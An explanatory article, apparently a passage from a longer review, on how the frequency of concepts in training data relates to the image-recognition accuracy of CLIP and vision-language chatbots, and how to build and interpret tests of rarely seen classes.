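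They therefore ran a small study of their own on public figures. They found about 10,000 people from the database Wikidata in the captions, sampled 360 across the range of frequencies, and asked the generator Stable Diffusion for a "headshot" of each. Six volunteers compared the images with real photos and judged whether each showed the right person. The volunteers' scores also rose roughly in line with log frequency. These scores are better evidence than the attractiveness scores, because an attractive picture can still show the wrong person.

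### Two controls

The trend could instead come from near-copies of test images in the training data. A dataset with a million dog photos is more likely to contain near-copies of the dog photos in the test than a dataset with ten, and a model might do well on dogs only because of those near-copies.

To test whether near-copies explain the trend, Udandarao and colleagues used LAION-200M, a version of LAION-400M without duplicates. They removed the 50 million pictures most similar to ImageNet's validation pictures and repeated the analysis on a CLIP model trained on the remaining 150 million. Accuracy fell a lot, so the similar pictures had been helping, but it still rose with log frequency. Near-copies therefore can't be the whole explanation, at least for ImageNet. The control is weaker for the other datasets, because the removal step didn't measure similarity to their test pictures. Removing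 near-copies also doesn't control for difficulty, since a rare snake still looks like other snakes.

For the other control, the researchers used SynthCI-30M, a set of 30 million generated pictures with generated captions, whose makers deliberately chose a different mix of concepts from the web's. Much the same concepts are common in every web dataset, so another web dataset couldn't separate the effect of frequency from other advantages of being common online, such as better photos or more careful captions. The log-linear trend appeared again in SynthCI-30M.

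This rules out explanations that need real web photos and captions, or the web's particular mix of concepts. The data isn't fully independent of the web, though, because image generators also learn from web pictures. Udandarao and colleagues generated pictures of 25 rare and 25 common concepts and used each picture to search a collection of real photos. The top result showed the right concept 8 to 13 percentage points less often for the rare concepts. If some concepts are rare both on the web and in SynthCI-30M, their synthetic pictures may also be worse, which would lower accuracy for a reason other than the number of pictures.

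### ImageNet class by class

Combining 17 test datasets could also help produce a trend between frequency and accuracy even if frequency made no difference within any one dataset. For example, satellite images are hard for CLIP, and their class names rarely appear in captions. A result from a single dataset avoids this problem.

Parashar and colleagues compared accuracy on each of ImageNet's 1,000 classes with the number of LAION captions about that class, averaging over logarithmic bins. They tested OpenCLIP, an open version of CLIP, using models trained on LAION-400M and on LAION-2B. Accuracy rose strongly with frequency for both models. This supports the main result using counts from captions alone.

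They then used the LAION counts for OpenAI's CLIP and for MetaCLIP, whose training data isn't public, and found a similar pattern. Other benchmarks, such as sets of flower and pet images, showed the same trend.

### Scenes with several objects

Most pictures contain more than one thing, so a single count isn't enough to predict how well a model will handle them. Wiedemer, Sharma and colleagues (2025), in *Pretraining Frequency Predicts Compositional Generalization of CLIP on Real-World Tasks*, combined the counts of all *n* objects in a test example using their geometric mean:

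$$f_{\text{avg}} = \left(f_1 \times f_2 \times \dots \times f_n\right)^{1/n}$$

If one object has 100 training examples and another has a million, the geometric mean of the two counts is 10,000, while the ordinary average is about 500,000. With the geometric mean, the rare object therefore lowers the predicted accuracy a lot. Using the geometric mean assumes that a model has to recognise each object separately, so that the probabilities of recognising each one multiply.

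The researchers used the two retrieval datasets again. Each search either succeeds or fails, so they fitted a logistic curve, which predicts a probability between 0 and 1, instead of a straight line. They also separated the test examples whose objects had all appeared in the training data but never all together. These made up 17% to 44% of the examples when searching for pictures, and 89% to 98% when searching for captions.

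CLIP did nearly as well on the new combinations as on familiar ones, and the average frequency predicted its success on both. The relation was roughly linear but flattened for the best models, which already found the right answer almost every time. The relation also held for SynthCI-30M.

Some of these combinations may not have been new. Captions often leave out background objects, so a caption search can easily miss a combination that appears in the images. The study is also more of an extension than an independent replication, because it shares several researchers, its counting method and most of its models with the earlier one. Wiedemer and colleagues conclude that rare objects limit how well CLIP handles new combinations. The geometric mean partly builds this in, so the conclusion would be stronger if other averages fitted the results worse.

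### Chatbots that accept pictures

A chatbot's image encoder usually learns from one set of pictures, and its language model learns from another set how to use the encoder's output. A concept can be common in one set and rare in the other.

*Why are Visually-Grounded Language Models Bad at Image Classification?* (Zhang, Unell and colleagues, 2024) counts how often each ImageNet class appears in the second set for LLaVA-1.5-7B. The chatbot recognised 82.7% of pictures from classes that appeared over 10,000 times, but only 3.0% from classes that appeared fewer than 10 times. The rank correlation, which compares the order of the classes by frequency with their order by accuracy, was 0.76. The accuracy of LLaVA's CLIP encoder did not correlate with these counts.

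The encoder had therefore learned about many classes that LLaVA couldn't name. Zhang and colleagues confirmed this by training a simple classifier on the vectors in LLaVA's last layer. The classifier reached 77% accuracy on ImageNet, compared with 23% when LLaVA answered in words. Some of that gap may come from the scoring, which required the exact class name, so "snake" would count as wrong for a night snake.

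The correlation disappeared after further training on ImageNet, and accuracy rose to about 85%. ImageNet has a similar number of pictures for every class, so this is what one would expect if LLaVA's weak classes had simply lacked examples linking pictures to names. To predict a chatbot's failures, it helps to count concepts in both the encoder's training data and the chatbot's where possible, because counts from the encoder's data alone would not have predicted most of LLaVA's failures.

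The evidence for commercial chatbots is less direct because their training data is secret. *Why Do Vision Language Models Struggle To Recognize Human Emotions?* tested Gemini 2.5 Flash and Qwen2.5-VL on 45 videos of each of 11 emotions. The frequency of an emotion's name in English books correlated with Gemini's scores at 0.79 and with Qwen's at 0.80. For Chinese books, the correlations were 0.63 and 0.75.

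All four correlations are statistically significant, but they are based on only 11 emotions, and the 95% confidence interval for the 0.79 correlation runs from about 0.37 to 0.94. Rare words may also describe emotions that are harder to see. HiCMAE, a video classifier trained on an unbalanced set of emotion videos, scored 0.69 for happiness and 0.04 for helplessness, on a scale from 0 to 1. Helplessness was rare in its training videos, but it is probably also harder to recognise on a face.

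Zhu, Feng and colleagues (2025), in *GuessBench*, asked chatbots to identify pictures of things that players had built in the video game Minecraft. Accuracy correlated with the frequency of the concept. The chatbots also received hints giving the word's length and some of its letters. GPT-4o got 17.6% right from the hints alone, 22.6% from the picture alone and 57.8% from both. Common words are easier to guess from a few letters, so the hints, rather than vision, may explain part of the correlation.

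Newer image encoders still do worse on rare concepts, although the gap has narrowed. The best of 40 models that Udandarao and colleagues tested scored 72% on Let It Wag!, a test of rare concepts, and 83% on ImageNet. The smallest LAION-400M model scored 33% on Let It Wag! and 60% on ImageNet.

### The same pattern for facts

Language models are also less accurate on facts about things that rarely appear in their training text. *Revisiting Non-Verbatim Memorization in Large Language Models* (Nishida, Shikoda and colleagues, 2026) found that accuracy is associated both with how often a person or thing appears under any name and with how often the name used in the question appears. A model may answer a question about Pelé correctly but fail when the same question calls him Edson Arantes do Nascimento. Parashar and colleagues saw a similar effect in CLIP, whose accuracy improved when they replaced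 class names with more common synonyms.

The effect is clearer in some language models than in others. *Beyond Questions* (2026) sorted 600 people and things into three levels of popularity. DeepSeek V3.2 recalled 35% of the facts about the least popular ones and 47% about the most popular, while Llama 4 Scout recalled about 9% at every level. Llama 4 Scout recalled so little about popular subjects that it could hardly do worse on obscure ones, so its result is weak evidence against the pattern.

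Popularity measures can also miss entities on which models are less accurate. *Think Before You Link* (2026) tested models that use a picture and its text to identify the person or thing a name refers to. Accuracy fell for entities with few connections in a knowledge graph, a database of how things are related. Many of these entities weren't rare by the usual popularity measures. On average, the bottom 5% by the different measures overlapped by only 37%.

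## Checking how strong the relation is and whether frequency is the cause

For the ten CLIP models, the correlation between log frequency and the bin averages was 0.98 or 0.99. In *What Makes CLIP More Robust to Long-Tailed Pre-Training Data?*, Wen, Zhao and colleagues (2024) used 41 openly available CLIP models and found only a weak correlation between frequency and accuracy for individual ImageNet classes. The two results are compatible because averaging over many classes removes most of the variation that frequency doesn't explain.

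### Bin averages and individual classes

Suppose a test has 1,000 classes, and accuracy rises by 5 points for each tenfold increase in frequency. The base-10 logarithms of the frequencies have a standard deviation of 0.8, so about two-thirds of the classes are within a factor of six of the typical frequency. Accuracy also varies for reasons unrelated to frequency, such as how closely a class resembles others, with a standard deviation of 25 points.

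Frequency alone gives accuracy a standard deviation of 5 × 0.8 = 4 points. The correlation across individual classes is that figure divided by the total standard deviation:

$$r = \frac{4}{\sqrt{4^2 + 25^2}} \approx 0.16$$

Now sort the classes by frequency, cut the list into 20 bins of 50, and average the accuracy in each bin. Averaging 50 independent values divides their standard deviation by √50, so the unrelated variation shrinks from 25 points to about 3.5. The variation due to frequency hardly shrinks, because the classes in a bin have similar frequencies. The correlation across bins is therefore

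$$r = \frac{4}{\sqrt{4^2 + 3.5^2}} \approx 0.75$$

With four bins of 250 classes, the correlation would be about 0.92. Larger bins give a higher correlation from the same classes, so a binned correlation means little unless the bin sizes are known.

Which figure to use depends on the question:

| Question | Figure to use | In the example |
|---|---|---:|
| Do common classes do better as a group? | Correlation across bins | 0.75 |
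| How much better do they do? | Slope of the line | 5 points per tenfold increase |
| Does frequency predict how well a particular class will do? | Correlation across classes | 0.16 |

Squaring the correlation of 0.16 shows that frequency accounts for about 2.5% of the variation in accuracy between classes. Predicting each class's accuracy from the line gives a typical error of 25.0 points, compared with 25.3 for predicting the overall average for every class. If one class is 100 times as common as another, the line predicts that its accuracy will be 10 points higher, but it will have the higher accuracy only about 61% of the time, assuming the remaining variation follows a bell curve. With 50 classes at each of those frequencies, the common group will have the higher average about 98% of the time. Frequency can therefore be a good way to choose a group of classes to test, even when it is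 a poor predictor of accuracy for any one class.

Measurement errors also lower the correlation across classes, but probably not by much. ImageNet has 50 test pictures per class, so an accuracy of 60% has a standard error of about 7 points, which is small compared with the 25 points. If the counts were typically wrong by a factor of 2.5, the correlation in the example would fall only from 0.16 to 0.14.

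Real results look similar. Wen and colleagues found 29 ImageNet classes that appeared fewer than ten times in the captions of YFCC-15M. A CLIP model trained on that dataset averaged 48% accuracy on them, ranging from 0% to 100%. The three classes with three captions each scored 88%, 94% and 100%. Some of these counts are probably too low, since the two classes with no matching captions still scored 48% and 20%. When the researchers binned all the ImageNet classes by frequency, the rare classes did worse on average, but accuracy varied a lot within each bin.

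Parashar and colleagues compared accuracy on the least frequent fifth of ImageNet classes with accuracy on the rest. A model trained on LAION-400M scored 55.2% on the least frequent classes and 64.8% on the others. With LAION-2B, the scores were 61.0% and 68.0%.

The correlation across individual classes is sometimes strong. For LLaVA on ImageNet it was 0.76, probably because some classes were over a thousand times as frequent as others in its training data.

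### Why CLIP depends less on frequency than an ordinary classifier

To compare CLIP fairly with an ordinary classifier, Wen and colleagues trained both on the same pictures, using the same type of image encoder. The pictures needed both labels and captions, so the team used ImageNet-Captions, which matches about 450,000 ImageNet pictures to their original titles, descriptions and tags on Flickr.

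For each model, they calculated the Spearman rank correlation between a class's frequency and its accuracy, and between its frequency and the number of test pictures the model assigned to it. The second correlation shows whether the model gives common labels too often. They chose rankings because the usual Pearson correlation can miss a relation in very unbalanced web data, even on a logarithmic scale.

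Both correlations were weaker for CLIP. More detailed captions further weakened the link between frequency and accuracy, and raised overall accuracy. But even when CLIP's captions were only templates, such as "a photo of a" followed by the class name, its predictions favoured common classes less than the classifier's did. Those captions contain little more information than the labels, so something in the training procedure must also have helped.

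The main difference is which wrong answers each model has to reject. An ordinary classifier compares every picture with all 1,000 classes, while CLIP compares it only with the captions in the batch. A batch of 1,024 pairs from ImageNet-Captions covers only about 600 classes.

This matters most for rare classes. In ImageNet-LT, where a rare class can have 5 of the 115,846 pictures, one pass through the data takes 114 batches of 1,024. Training an ordinary classifier pushes the rare class's score down in all 114. If CLIP trained on the same pictures with template captions, the rare class's caption would appear in at most five batches. In the other 109 or more, the class wouldn't be a possible answer, so nothing would directly push its score down. Common classes would appear in nearly every batch and be compared mostly with each other.

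Wen and colleagues tested this by training the ordinary classifier to choose from a changing subset of classes. Its bias fell to about the level of CLIP with template captions. Smaller subsets reduced the bias more, but subsets of around 100 classes worked best overall because they also improved accuracy. This is good evidence for the explanation because the researchers changed only the list of possible answers.

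They then used LAIONet, a set of 3.26 million LAION pictures matched to ImageNet classes, to find out how the data affects CLIP:

- **Imbalance** made CLIP depend more on frequency. Models did better in this respect when the researchers gave the web pictures the milder class distribution of ImageNet-Captions.
- **Diversity** made it depend less on frequency. The researchers varied this by loosening the filter that decided which pictures belonged to a class, while keeping the total number of pictures the same.
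- **Scale** also made it depend less on frequency. They trained on samples from one thirty-second of LAIONet up to the whole set, and the correlation fell as overall accuracy rose.

CLIP also benefited from pictures of things outside the 1,000 test classes, which an ordinary classifier can't use because it has no labels for them.

Frequency correlates weakly with accuracy on ImageNet. For models trained on at least 400 million pairs, it also had little relation to accuracy on most other test sets, but the relation was stronger for bird species, flowers and satellite images. Someone building a bird identifier should therefore calculate the correlation for birds.

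### Other explanations for low accuracy on tail classes

Tail classes could have low accuracy because they are harder to recognize rather than because they are rare. Udandarao and colleagues ran two controls, one that removed similar pictures and one that used synthetic data, but neither rules this out.

**Many rare classes are species that look alike.** The common ImageNet classes in LAION-400M include T-shirts, mobile phones and geese, while most of the rare ones are species such as the barn spider and the earth star fungus. T-shirts are easy to tell from nearly everything else, but a barn spider looks much like other spiders. Wen and colleagues found that models trained on at least 400 million pairs could separate even their worst classes from most others and confused them mainly with a few close neighbours.

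One way to separate frequency from difficulty is to compare rare and common species that look equally similar to their relatives. Another is to train a model on the same number of pictures for every class. If the model still does worse on classes that are rare on the web, those classes are probably harder to recognize.

In *AnchorScore*, Ma and Zhang (2026) used CLIP's accuracy on each class as a measure of difficulty. They tested six chatbots on pictures of 13 classroom activities. Average accuracy was over 97% for writing on a blackboard but only 12% for the class "answer". "Answer" is a very common word, but it is hard to tell from a still picture whether someone is answering a question. The rank correlation between CLIP's accuracy and the chatbots' was 0.77 for these activities and 0.82 in a second test with 40 everyday actions. The relation remained after they controlled for how common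 the classes are on the web.

This suggests that some classes are hard for many models for reasons other than being rare on the web. However, CLIP's accuracy on a class depends partly on how many pictures of that class it was trained on, and chatbots are trained on similar web data. A class could be hard for all of them because it is rare in the training pictures they have in common, and a general measure of web presence might not show this.

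**Tail classes may have ambiguous or unfamiliar names.** If the name is the problem, changing it should raise accuracy on the same pictures. Parashar and colleagues replaced each class name with its most common synonym in LAION, changing "thorn apple" to "datura", for example. Accuracy on their flower test rose from 68.0% to 76.6%.

But the new names closed only a little of the gap between common and rare classes. On ImageNet, the gap for the LAION-400M model fell from 9.6 points to 9.2. Averaged over nine test sets, it fell by about a sixth, from 13.2 points to 10.9. The new names were also more common and, in some cases, clearer, so the test can't separate the effects of frequency and ambiguity. Measuring the effect of ambiguity alone would require clearer names that were about as rare as the originals.

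**Tail classes may have noisier test labels.** Labellers are more likely to confuse two kinds of spider than two unrelated classes, such as T-shirts and geese. Wen and colleagues also point out that ImageNet has separate classes called "sunglass" and "sunglasses", and more training data can't fix errors caused by such a distinction. Specialists could check this explanation by relabelling a sample of test pictures from rare and common classes. If wrong labels cause the gap, it should shrink when the model's answers are scored against the new labels.

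Wrong labels are unlikely to explain the worst failures. If 20% of the pictures labelled "night snake" showed another snake, a model that recognised every snake would still score 80%, but CLIP scores under 10%. Udandarao and colleagues also checked the labels in Let It Wag! by hand, but models did much worse on it than on ImageNet.

### Changing the number of examples

The most direct way to test whether frequency affects accuracy is to change the number of training examples for the same classes. Places-LT was created this way, by removing pictures from some of its classes. An ordinary classifier trained on the reduced data did much worse on the classes with few pictures, but zero-shot CLIP, whose training data had not been cut this way, did not. Those classes weren't harder to begin with, so removing the pictures very likely caused the classifier's gap.

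Wen and colleagues made a more extreme cut, leaving one picture or none for each tail class in ImageNet-Captions. CLIP models trained from scratch on this data failed on those classes. Accuracy on them was much better, even for classes with no pictures, when the researchers used a fixed text encoder from an already trained CLIP model. That encoder had learned the class names from hundreds of millions of other image-text pairs, which a count of only the new training data would leave out.

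Zhang and colleagues added examples instead of removing them. At first, LLaVA named only 5.9% of flowers and 0.0% of car models correctly. After training on labelled pictures of the same classes, it got 97.6% and 90.4%. Training on ordinary captions that included the class name, such as a sentence about a guinea pig playing in the grass, worked nearly as well, with 92.0% for flowers and 85.4% for cars.

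#### Bird species in LLaVA

*Benchmarking Large Vision-Language Models on Fine-Grained Image Tasks* (Yu, Xie and colleagues, 2026) introduces FG-BMK, a benchmark with 1.01 million questions about similar-looking things such as bird species and aircraft types. LLaVA's accuracy on yes-or-no questions about the species in bird photos ranged from about 30% for some species to nearly 90% for others.

Each photo had one question with the right species and one with a wrong species, so guessing would give 50%. LLaVA did worse than guessing on the birds where it scored 30%, so it may have been consistently attaching the wrong names to them. Some of the spread in scores is also luck, because each species had only a few dozen test photos.

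Yu and colleagues then fine-tuned LLaVA on the same number of photos and questions for every species. Accuracy became consistently high, and the gap between species nearly disappeared. They also found similar gaps between classes in other chatbots, including GPT-5.4 and Gemini 3.5 Flash, and for aircraft, flowers and dogs.

This shows that LLaVA can learn the species it was bad at, so they aren't too hard for it to recognise. It is weaker evidence that the original problem was imbalance, because the fine-tuning both balanced the data and added many examples of every bird. With enough examples, accuracy on every species could approach 100%, so any gap between species would be small. Fine-tuning on the same total number of photos in unbalanced proportions would be a useful comparison.

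Yu and colleagues also searched the data used to train LLaVA to connect pictures with language, and found that these bird species were almost absent from it. Differences in frequency there therefore couldn't explain why accuracy was 30% for one species and 90% for another. This is consistent with the strong correlation that Zhang and colleagues found for LLaVA on ImageNet, because class frequencies varied widely there but hardly varied among these birds.

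They conclude that the differences come largely from LLaVA's language model, which had read about some birds more than others before it was connected to an image encoder. This is plausible, but they reached it mostly by elimination. They didn't count the bird names in the language model's training text, and the image encoder had also learned from hundreds of millions of web pictures in which some birds are much more common than others. Connecting the same encoder to a different language model would be a good test. If the combined model then had trouble with different species, the language model would be the more likely cause.

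#### Satellite and medical images

LLaVA had visual information about many ImageNet classes it couldn't name. Yu and colleagues looked for the same problem in specialised images by training a *linear probe*, a simple classifier, on labelled vectors from a chatbot's image encoder. The table compares probes with the chatbots' own answers for ordinary photos of aircraft, remote-sensing images of aircraft seen from above, and photos of skin conditions.

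| Chatbot | Images | Linear probe | Multiple choice | Yes or no |
|---|---|---:|---:|---:|
| LLaVA | Ordinary aircraft photos | 62.5% | 58.8% | 77.6% |
| LLaVA | Aircraft from above | 94.8% | 60.3% | 71.6% |
| LLaVA | Skin conditions | 81.3% | 41.8% | 59.6% |
| Qwen3.0-VL | Ordinary aircraft photos | 55.7% | 92.3% | 81.4% |
| Qwen3.0-VL | Aircraft from above | 96.0% | 71.3% | 62.9% |
| Qwen3.0-VL | Skin conditions | 72.5% | 66.5% | 67.7% |

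The columns aren't directly comparable. The probe learned from labelled examples and had to choose among all the classes, while the chatbot was given a list of options in multiple-choice questions and could get half of the yes-or-no questions right by guessing. The number of classes also differs, with 100 types in the ordinary aircraft photos and 27 in the images from above. But these differences don't easily explain the size of the gap for aircraft seen from above, where both encoders separate the types almost perfectly and both chatbots often choose the wrong name.

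Yu and colleagues attribute this to a shortage of specialised concepts in the training data. They didn't count these concepts, but satellite images are rare in LAION, and fine-tuning on specialised images greatly improved the chatbots' answers. The encoder can already tell the aircraft apart from above, so the missing examples are probably ones that link pictures of the aircraft to their names. Adding more unlabelled satellite images would do little to help.

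## Finding and testing the classes a model has seldom seen

Counting how often each class appears in the training data can narrow thousands of classes to a few hundred worth testing. Existing tests often have few pictures of those classes, so someone usually has to collect more.

### Building a test from counts

1. Rank the concepts by frequency in the model's training data, or in several similar datasets if that data is secret.
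2. Drop concepts with a count of zero, since the search may simply have missed them.
3. Gather new pictures of the rarest concepts that remain.
4. Remove duplicates, including any pictures that also appear in the training data.
5. Have someone who knows the subject check every label by hand. A web search for a rare snake often returns its commoner relatives.
6. Keep the same number of pictures for each class, so that no class dominates the score.

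It also helps to collect pictures of some common classes in the same way. Otherwise, a low score could come from the new pictures being harder rather than the classes being rare.

### Let It Wag!

Udandarao and colleagues built their test, Let It Wag!, from the 290 least frequent concepts across all the datasets they had searched. They downloaded pictures from the web, removed duplicates and outliers, and checked the labels by hand. This left 130,000 pictures, or about 450 per concept.

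The list includes animals that are easy to confuse with their relatives, such as the worm snake and two birds, the tropical kingbird and the chuck-will's-widow. It also includes eggnog, the ocarina (a small wind instrument), and activities such as pizza tossing. All the concepts came from existing benchmarks, two of which consist entirely of birds.

All 40 CLIP models did much worse on Let It Wag! than on ImageNet. Udandarao and colleagues give the drop as up to 20 points, though the smallest LAION-400M model dropped 27. For the higher-capacity models, they fitted a line with a slope of 1.58:

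$$\text{Let It Wag! accuracy} = 1.58 \times \text{ImageNet accuracy} + c$$

A model that scores 10 points higher on ImageNet therefore tends to score 15.8 points higher on Let It Wag!, so the gap between the two tests shrinks by 5.8 points. With a slope of 1, the gap would stay the same as models improved.

This sounds as if rare concepts are catching up, but the number of mistakes gives a different impression.

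| Model | ImageNet | Let It Wag! | Gap | Mistakes on Let It Wag! ÷ mistakes on ImageNet |
|---|---:|---:|---:|---:|
| Smallest LAION-400M model | 60% | 33% | 27 points | 1.7 |
| Best of the 40 models | 83% | 72% | 11 points | 1.6 |

The best model makes about 58% fewer mistakes than the smallest LAION-400M model on both Let It Wag! and ImageNet. Accuracy rises by more points on Let It Wag! because the smallest model made more mistakes there. If models always made 1.58 times as many mistakes on Let It Wag! as on ImageNet, the slope would be 1.58, and the gap would close only as both scores approached 100%.

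Rarity may not account for the whole gap either. ImageNet has fewer rare species among its classes, and its pictures were collected differently.

The researchers also used three image generators to make pictures of the 290 concepts. Some pictures for "chuck-will's-widow" showed the wrong bird, and some for "ocarina" showed nothing recognisable as an ocarina.

### The night snake

CLIP's accuracy was below 10% on more than ten ImageNet classes. Parashar and colleagues picked out the night snake because it was one of the rarest in their caption counts. Among models from 2023, GPT-4V and LLaVA couldn't recognise it, and the image generators DALL-E 3 and SD-XL couldn't draw it.

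This example shows that researchers can use counts from a public dataset to find a weakness in a system whose training data is secret. One species isn't enough to show how often these systems failed on rare classes.

These results are too old to describe current chatbots, but Yu and colleagues found gaps between species in GPT-5.4 and Gemini 3.5 Flash, which shows that the general problem remains.

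### From common things to obscure ones

*WorldVQA* (Zhou, Shao and colleagues, 2026) tests how well chatbots can name things in pictures, from famous landmarks to obscure species and crafts. It has 3,500 questions in nine categories. Answers must be specific, so "dog" is wrong for a photo of a Bichon Frise.

The researchers tried the questions on five leading models and discarded those that all five got right, along with some other easy ones. In the final test, 28% of the questions are ones that none of the five could answer. People then checked these questions again for unclear pictures and wrong answers.

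Zhou and colleagues checked whether the hard questions were about rare things by looking up each name's frequency in the vocabulary used to build MetaCLIP's training data. Names in the harder questions tended to be rarer. They conclude that the difficulty comes from rarity rather than unclear pictures, though some of it may come from rare things looking more alike.

Moonshot AI, which created WorldVQA, also makes the Kimi models. The July figures below come from the results Kimi (2026) published with its K3 model.

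| Developer | January 2026 | July 2026 |
|---|---:|---:|
| OpenAI | GPT-5.2: 28.0% | GPT-5.6 Sol: 41.8% |
| Anthropic | Claude Opus 4.5: 36.8% | Claude Fable 5: 56.7% |
| Moonshot AI | Kimi K2.5: 46.3% | Kimi K3: 51.0% |

Models could decline to answer in the January test but not in the July test, which used a version called ForceAnswer. This change probably explains little of the improvement. GPT-5.2 declined 5.4% of the questions, and if it had been right on those as often as on the rest, its score would have risen by only 1.6 points.

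Models are clearly getting better at naming objects. The test leaves out the easiest questions, so scores on it, including Claude Fable 5's 56.7%, are lower than they would be on a random sample of objects. The overall scores don't show how much of the improvement was on the rarest objects.

Species seem to be a particular problem for only some models. Zhou and colleagues describe nature as a weak category, and Gemini 3 Pro scored 45.1 on nature and 59.4 on sports, on a scale that combines accuracy with willingness to answer. But only half of the 16 models scored lower on nature than they did overall.

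Chatbots' stated confidence also gave little warning of their errors. Gemini 3 Pro reported at least 95% confidence on over 85% of the questions but got fewer than half of them right. Asking a chatbot how sure it is would therefore be a poor way to find its weak classes.

#### Knowing about a thing without recognising it

A chatbot may know a lot about something it can't recognise. Min, Kim and colleagues (2026), in *Find the Clue, Not the Scene*, gave four recent open models 1,257 questions about people, places and other things shown in pictures. On average, 76.3% of the wrong answers came from mistaking the thing in the picture for something else. When the researchers replaced the picture with the thing's name, the models got 84.9% of those questions right.

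Model size may help less with recognition than with knowledge. *Evaluating Cultural Knowledge Editing in Vision-Language Models* (2026) compares how well models describe cultural concepts with how well they recognise them in pictures. Between the 4-billion and 27-billion-parameter versions of Gemma 3, description improved by about 29 points and recognition by 11. For Qwen3-VL, going from 4 to 32 billion parameters added 21 points to description and fewer than 2 to recognition. A test of seldom-seen classes therefore has to use pictures, because questions in words could make a model seem much better at recognition than it is.

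A model can also fail when it has learned enough to succeed. Min and colleagues took questions that a model answered correctly in only some of eight attempts, and inserted a sentence into its reasoning before its first wrong guess. Accuracy rose by 13.3 points when the sentence pointed out a distinctive detail, such as the keys that identify Saint Peter in a painting, and by 2.1 points when it described the picture in general terms. Such failures may be fixable without more training examples.

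### Rare scenes and rare emotions

In *RRS-10K*, Lai, Qi and colleagues (2026) tested 52 models on 10,738 overhead images of military sites. The images come from 24 countries, and the 20 tasks range from naming the type of site to estimating distances. Gemini 3 Flash had the highest average score, 71.4%, and GPT-5.4 averaged 64.0%.

Scores varied widely between tasks, which the averages do not show. Gemini 3 Flash scored 87.9% at choosing among detailed types of site, such as kinds of radar station, while GPT-5.4 scored 41.2%. When asked to draw a box around an object described in words, GPT-5.4 scored 49.9%, GPT-4o 14.9% and Gemini 3 Flash zero.

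Most questions had four options, so guessing would give 25% accuracy. The researchers selected the incorrect options from candidates that a CLIP-based model had ranked by how well they matched the image. They discarded the worst matches as too easy and the best as too confusing. This makes the questions fairer but removes some of the mistakes a model would be most likely to make in practice.

The researchers chose military sites because they consider such sites rare, but they didn't count how often the sites appear in any training data. They also didn't run the same tasks on common scenes, so the results show how well models handle this kind of image, but not how much rarity lowers their accuracy.

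In *Why Do Vision Language Models Struggle To Recognize Human Emotions?*, Qwen2.5-VL scored 0.54 for happiness, 0.07 for disappointment and 0 for helplessness on a scale from 0 to 1. Models often labelled disappointment as sadness but hardly ever labelled sadness as disappointment. The similarity between the two emotions probably doesn't fully explain this, because we would expect it to cause mistakes in both directions.

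The researchers conclude that models fall back on common labels. Models may also choose "sadness" because it is a broader word that could fairly describe many disappointed faces. Either way, a model's wrong answers are worth recording because they show which labels it gives to images from rare classes.

### Common problems with these tests

#### Too few pictures

Suppose a model's true accuracy is 50% on each of 290 classes. The table shows what could happen by chance with different numbers of test pictures.

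| Pictures per class | 95% margin of error for one class | Classes expected to score 10% or less by chance |
|---:|---:|---:|
| 10 | ±31 points | 3 |
| 50 | ±14 points | 0 |
| 450 | ±5 points | 0 |

With ten pictures per class, a few classes would probably score very badly by chance, even though they were no worse than the rest. All 2,900 pictures together would still measure the average accuracy to within about 2 points. A small test can therefore show that rare classes do badly as a group, but identifying the worst ones takes many more pictures.

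Chatbots add another source of random variation, because they can answer the same question correctly on one attempt and wrongly on the next. Asking about each picture several times reduces this variation, but it can't replace having more pictures.

#### The wrong list of classes

Accuracy depends on which other labels the model can choose from. A night snake is easy to identify when the other labels are kitchen tools but hard when they are other snakes.

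An answer list made up only of rare classes can also hide the most important mistake, which is confusing a rare class with a common one. For example, if a model tends to call every disappointed face "sad", the test can't reveal this unless "sad" is on the list. The list should therefore include common classes related to the rare ones, even if the test has no pictures of the common classes. But it shouldn't include two names for the same thing, because the model could then be marked wrong for a correct answer.

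#### Choosing pictures that a model gets wrong

One way to make a test harder is to keep the pictures that an existing model fails on. In *What Remains OOD?*, Luo, Yang and colleagues (2026) collected pictures for 560 phrases, including fictional things and objects from unusual viewpoints. They used one of OpenAI's CLIP models to remove pictures that resembled ordinary categories. For the harder half of their benchmark, they kept pictures that the same model matched poorly to their own phrases.

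Average recognition on this harder part was 22.8% for models released in 2021, 48.4% for 2022, 41.1% for 2023, 51.4% for 2024 and 52.4% for 2025. The researchers conclude that later models aren't always better. However, the filter selected against a CLIP model from 2021, which probably made that year's models look worse than they were.

The filter may also have collected mislabelled pictures. Luo and colleagues removed unusable files by hand but left in mistakes from the web search. If a search for one bird returned a photo of another, CLIP would match the photo poorly to the phrase, and the photo could end up in the harder part. A model that correctly rejected the photo would then be marked wrong. Checking the labels by hand would have fixed this.

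These 560 phrases also may not be rare in training data, since nobody counted how often they appear there. Choosing classes by frequency avoids tailoring the test to one model's weaknesses.

#### Test pictures that end up in training data

Test pictures taken from the web may already be in a model's training data, and publishing a test makes it easier for later models to learn from it. Zhou and colleagues compared their pictures with LAION and Common Crawl, a public archive of web pages, and discarded near-copies. They replaced these with screenshots from videos, which are less likely to be in a dataset of still pictures. But they could only check public data collected before the test came out.

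Testers can take new photographs after the model's training data was collected and keep them private. If a model does much better on the old pictures of a class than on equally difficult new ones, it was probably trained on the old ones.

#### A ranking from someone else's data

A concept that is rare in LAION may be common in a company's own training data. *Qwen3-VL Technical Report* (2025) reports that most real-world things are rare in the raw data, so the developers changed how they sampled it to reduce the imbalance. They also wrote fuller captions that name the main thing in each picture. A list of rare concepts from LAION could therefore include many that Qwen3-VL has seen often.

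Let It Wag! partly avoids this problem by using concepts that are rare across several datasets. Another safeguard is to also test some classes from the middle of the ranking. If the model is no more accurate on these than on the supposedly rare ones, the ranking may not reflect the model's training data.

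## Measuring how often a concept appears in a given setting

A model can recognise a common object in its usual surroundings but fail when the object appears somewhere unusual. Qu and Xie gave CLIP two generated pictures of a music speaker, one with a cable around it and one with butter melting onto it. CLIP recognised the first speaker but called the second a joystick. The number of speakers in the training data can't predict this difference, because both pictures show a speaker, but the number of times speakers appear with butter might.

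### Co-occurrence and PMI

The *co-occurrence count* of two concepts is the number of training examples that contain both. A count may be low because the pairing is unusual or because one of the concepts is rare. *Pointwise mutual information* (PMI) distinguishes these cases by comparing the count with the number expected if the concepts appeared independently.

Suppose a dataset has 400 million captions, of which 100,000 contain "broom" and 2 million contain "kitchen". One caption in 200 mentions a kitchen. If the two words were unrelated, one in 200 broom captions would mention a kitchen too, which makes 500 captions. PMI is the logarithm of the observed count divided by this expected count. With *N* captions in total, *n*ₐ containing one word, *n*ᵦ containing the other and *n*ₐᵦ containing both,

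$$\text{PMI}(a,b) = \ln\frac{p(a,b)}{p(a)\,p(b)} = \ln\frac{N \, n_{ab}}{n_a \, n_b}$$

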